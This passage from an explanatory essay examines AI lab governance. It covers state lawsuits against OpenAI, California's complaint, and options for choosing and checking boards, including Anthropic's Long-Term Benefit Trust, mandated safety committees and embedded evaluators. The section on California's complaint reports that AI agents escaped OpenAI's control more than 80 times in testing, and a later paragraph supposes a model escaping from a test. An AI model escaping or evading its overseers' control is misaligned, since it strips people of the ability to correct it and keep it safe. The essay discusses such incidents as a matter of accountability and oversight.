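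Musk's suit did more to inform the public than to enforce the charity's purpose. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit, Schizer's reading of the bylaws and the messages about the 2023 board came out through the trial. The attorneys general had spent a year reviewing OpenAI's confidential papers without making comparable evidence public. Musk also ran a competing AI company, so his interest in exposing OpenAI was not purely charitable. Few other charities have a donor with the motive and the money to bring such a suit.

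### The states go to court

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of hiding ChatGPT's dangers, including from children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT users (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These cases concern a product, so the states could have brought them against a company with any kind of board.

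The two states that had negotiated the restructuring agreements responded to the Hugging Face incident with subpoenas. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring.

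California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

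The complaint also quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control and attributes the warning to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

The defendants are the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The first claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim comes from charity law. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law.

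OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

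The memorandum obliged OpenAI to meet Bonta's office regularly and give it "timely information about its operations". Within a year, the office was nonetheless using subpoenas and complaining about the answers, and the meetings did not prevent a lawsuit. If the state's account is right, the memorandum has a serious weakness, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the two sides disagree about how much detail a regulator needs.

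### Why didn't California use charity law?

Bonta probably chose general law over charity law because of what he could prove. For a charity-law claim against the Foundation's directors, he would have to show what they knew and how they had failed in their duties, and the business judgment rule would protect honest mistakes. An unfair-competition claim can rest on what OpenAI told the public and what it did. The complaint's introduction groups the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not single out any decision by the Foundation's board.

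Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of money meant for the public. If California wins everything it has asked for, the company may have to test its models differently, but the same directors will remain and choose their successors.

It also weakens one argument for the 2025 settlement, that keeping a charity in control keeps the attorneys general involved. California could have brought the same two claims against an AI company with no nonprofit above it. The charity makes a further case possible, against directors who appoint the wrong people to the company's board or fail to stop a dangerous release. Bonta has not given up that option, because the memorandum reserves all the state's rights. To use it, he would need to find out what the safety committee knew before July 2026.

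## How else could an AI lab's controlling board be chosen and checked?

Some proposals would stop the sitting board from choosing directors. Others would let it keep choosing them but give outsiders more information or a better chance of stopping a bad decision. David Schizer, the law professor who later testified for Musk, offered a way to judge these proposals in *Enhancing Efficiency at Nonprofits with Analysis and Disclosure* (2020). He argued that anyone who monitors a nonprofit needs the incentive to do the work, the influence to make managers respond and the information to know when something is wrong. It is hard to think of anyone with all three who could oversee an AI lab.

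The table compares the main options. One is already in use at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has the power to elect most of the directors.

| Option | Who selects directors? | Who removes them? | Who can sue? | Who learns more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Members | Members | Members and the attorney general | Members, who can inspect records |
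| A public official as appointer | The official | The official, if the charter allows it | No change | The official, if the charter provides for it |
| Separate foundation and company boards | Foundation directors choose both boards | Foundation directors | No change | Nobody new |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees choose four of seven, founders three | Trustees remove their four, with a possible employee vote on one | The company and some long-term stockholders can enforce the trust | Trustees |
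| A safety committee required by law | No change | No change | A regulator, if the law names one | Committee members |
| Disclosure and outside evaluators | No change | No change | Regulators and investors, over false statements | The public |

### Who could be a member?

Every American state lets nonprofits have voting members by statute, usually with rights modelled on those of shareholders. A charity can choose which of these rights to grant in its governing documents, and its members need not be the people it serves. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore create members without a new law, but its directors would have to vote to give up their sole control.

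The case for members is that many boards do little monitoring. In 2007 Francie Ostrower of the Urban Institute surveyed more than 5,000 American nonprofits and found that only 32% of boards were very active in monitoring their organisation's performance, and 44% in planning its future. The survey supports the complaint that boards are often inactive, but it doesn't show that members would change this. Until the 1980s, most shareholders in American companies were individuals with small holdings, too scattered to police the companies they owned. Large institutional investors later had more success.

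OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, who cannot practically meet to elect a board. ChatGPT's users could vote, but they would have little reason to study the candidates, and anyone able to sign up enough accounts could control the result. Employees know far more about the company and would turn out to vote, but many of them own shares in it, which gives them a financial interest in the board's decisions.

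A small group of institutions might work better. Universities, scientific academies and consumer groups could each hold one vote, which would make the membership hard to pack and give it some expertise. But they would have little incentive to spend time on the job. Some would also want grants from the Foundation, and someone would still have to choose the institutions.

### Could a public official choose the board?

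Delaware law may allow the US president to appoint a nonprofit's directors. The main discussion of this is the US Department of Justice's *Presidential Appointment of the Board of Directors of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (1982), a legal opinion about a broadcaster organised as a Delaware nonprofit. The Central Intelligence Agency had secretly funded its two predecessors, and by 1982 Congress supplied more than 99% of the broadcaster's operating money. A self-perpetuating board ran the broadcaster and repeatedly quarrelled with the federal agency that oversaw its funding.

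Congress settled the dispute by requiring the broadcaster, as a condition of future funding, to amend its certificate of incorporation so that the agency's board members would become its directors. The president appointed those board members with the Senate's consent and could remove them at will.

The broadcaster's Delaware lawyers thought this was unlawful because a nonprofit's directors could not hand such a basic decision to an outsider whose interests might conflict with the charity's. The Department of Justice predicted that Delaware's courts would disagree. It reasoned that the law restricts directors from giving away the management of a corporation, but this amendment gave away only the choice of managers. It also pointed to Pennsylvania, where the governor selected some trustees of universities incorporated as nonprofits.

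The Benwood ruling was an obvious difficulty because the court had refused to let trustees commit to one another's chosen successors. The department read the case narrowly. In its view, the agreement failed because it no longer served any purpose, so the ruling did not forbid all outside influence over who fills seats.

In an earlier Delaware case, a hospital association's trustees used the bylaws to make themselves members. The courts struck down the change because the existing members had not approved it. The department believes an amendment to the certificate would have survived if the members had approved it. OpenAI's members are its directors, so they would normally have to agree before anyone outside could appoint board members.

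Congress used its control of funding to get what it wanted, but the OpenAI Foundation does not depend on public money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had considerable leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted their consent to restructure, but their agreements did not change how the Foundation's directors are chosen.

The opinion is encouraging for reformers but not strong authority. Lawyers working for the president, whose power was at issue, were predicting how state law would apply, and they relied on "the unusual facts" of the case. A president already directed the foreign policy that the broadcaster was meant to serve, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to direct an AI lab on behalf of humanity.

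The political objection is more serious. A president who could dismiss the board of a leading AI developer at will would have great power over the technology, and might use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Congress limited that danger at the broadcaster by allowing no more than five directors from one party. An AI lab would need stronger protection, such as fixed terms, removal only for cause, and several officials who each appoint one or two directors.

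### Separate the foundation from the company

A more modest reform would let the Foundation's directors keep choosing their successors but bar them from the company's board. Nine of the eleven now sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, one of the scholars who defended Altman's dismissal, doubts that such directors can ignore the money. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.

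Foundations control several large Danish companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, through a holding company. In October 2025, after disagreeing with the foundation over how much of the company's board to replace, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave. The next month shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company too. A foundation with its own board can evidently replace a company's directors, although in this case both boards ended up with the same chair.

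Separation also makes it harder for the Foundation's directors to know what the company is doing. OpenAI partly addresses this through Paul Christiano, who sits on the Foundation's board and, Stokel-Walker reports, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. If most Foundation directors were also observers, they could follow the business without taking on a second set of duties. But they would still oversee a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, and still elect one another.

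### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, has gone further by giving most of the choice to people outside its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trustees could elect was due to rise gradually.

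The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and on the other three directors. They could keep that majority after giving away 98% of their ordinary stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes are cast in line with the public's. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no votes, though Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI in 2023 either.

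The blogger loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Self-perpetuation has therefore moved from the directors to the trustees. This is still an improvement on OpenAI's arrangement, because Anthropic's directors cannot keep themselves in office, and the people who choose most of them neither run the company nor profit from it.

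But nobody outside the Trust can vote a trustee out, so a lot depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

When Anthropic filed its registration statement, four of the five seats were full:

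- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have, but none of the four trustees is best known for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This criticism is fair if trustees must judge technical risks themselves, but less fair if their job is to find directors who can.

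*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic has also said that it consults them on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release. Those reports help, but the trustees' main remedy if they object is to replace directors. Frazier could not find an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

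### How secure is the Trust's majority?

The Trust only partly controls one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, one of the Trust's directors is "designated". If the Trust wants to fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote.

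Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the rule, as Reuters reports in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The founders elect three directors. If the designated director sided with those three, and employees refused to let the Trust remove that director, the founders' side would have a majority of the board. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees overpowered its board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a legal role over at least one seat, which might make a similar dispute more orderly but would not make it easier for the Trust to win.

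An empty seat can have a similar effect. By late October 2026, the Trust had filled only three of the four board seats it controls, so its appointees made up half of a six-person board. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the certificate in force earlier that month. The trustees have the right to appoint a majority, but they won't have one until they fill the vacancy.

Stockholders may also be able to change the Trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms Anthropic had not published. In October 2026, loops examined the certificate and found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. But the trust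 agreement was still secret, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the special share ends or passes to another holder. Its directors would still have to balance the company's public benefit purpose against profit, but that duty is a much weaker check than independent trustees who can replace them.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes lawyers who say that the right to enforce the trust in court belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is likely to sue the trustees for favoring investors too much.

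The Trust may matter more later. The founders' share disappears once their joint holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The board would then move to staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers, and the founders would no longer hold a majority of the general vote.

### A safety committee required by law

OpenAI agreed to its safety committee's current powers in negotiations with two states, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A legislature could require every large AI developer to have a safety committee with the power to halt a release. Labs could not then quietly abolish the committee once public attention had moved on, and a cautious lab would not be the only one constrained in this way.

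But a board usually chooses the members of its own committees. Anthropic's committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both to the board, so they have some independence from the founders, but neither is an AI researcher. A law could require committee members to have technical expertise and be appointed by outsiders. There would then be the same argument about who should appoint them, though over fewer seats.

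A committee also has to hear about a problem in time. Stokel-Walker explains that at OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can intervene, but it starts from an assessment by people who work for the company.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) doubts that any of these structures can resist commercial pressure. She compares Google, whose parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". She attributes this to the cost of building AI. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

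This is a good reason not to expect much from a company's legal form. But comparing three companies that compete for the same customers and capital cannot tell us how any of them would have behaved with a weaker structure. If OpenAI's safety committee did delay two models, as its chair testified, internal checks have had at least some effect.

Lévesque's argument is stronger against voluntary promises than against legal requirements. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company with this position might accept a rule that also bound its competitors, even if it would not adopt one alone.

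### Better information, without votes

Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well companies are governed because companies have to publish so little. Anthropic's stock market listing has helped, since much of what outsiders know about the Trust's current powers comes from a document required by securities law.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission extend two cybersecurity disclosure duties to AI. Public companies must already report serious cyber incidents within four days and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Under the proposal, they would also have to report systematic model failures promptly and explain annually how they govern AI.

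Securities law, however, exists to protect investors and requires companies to disclose what investors would consider important. If a model escapes from a test without affecting revenue, the company might decide that it need not report the incident. Even if these disclosure rules had applied to OpenAI, they might not have revealed many of the incidents it kept from the public.

State charity regulators can ask about harm to the public, but many lack the staff to do so. Cindy Lott and colleagues, in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), found that 31% of the states and territories they surveyed had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law, and only 19% had ten or more. California can already charge the OpenAI Foundation for the cost of experts. A general fee on very large charities could go further and pay for permanent staff, who could start asking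 questions without waiting for a restructuring or a scandal.

The newest source of information is evaluators who work inside the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI sets the scope of the work and can redact confidential information and request delays.

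These evaluators have no power over board seats, and they work under agreements with the companies they assess. They could still help directors who, like OpenAI's in 2023, no longer believe the chief executive they depend on. If the chief executive says that a new model needs no safety review, a director can ask an outside evaluator whether that is true.
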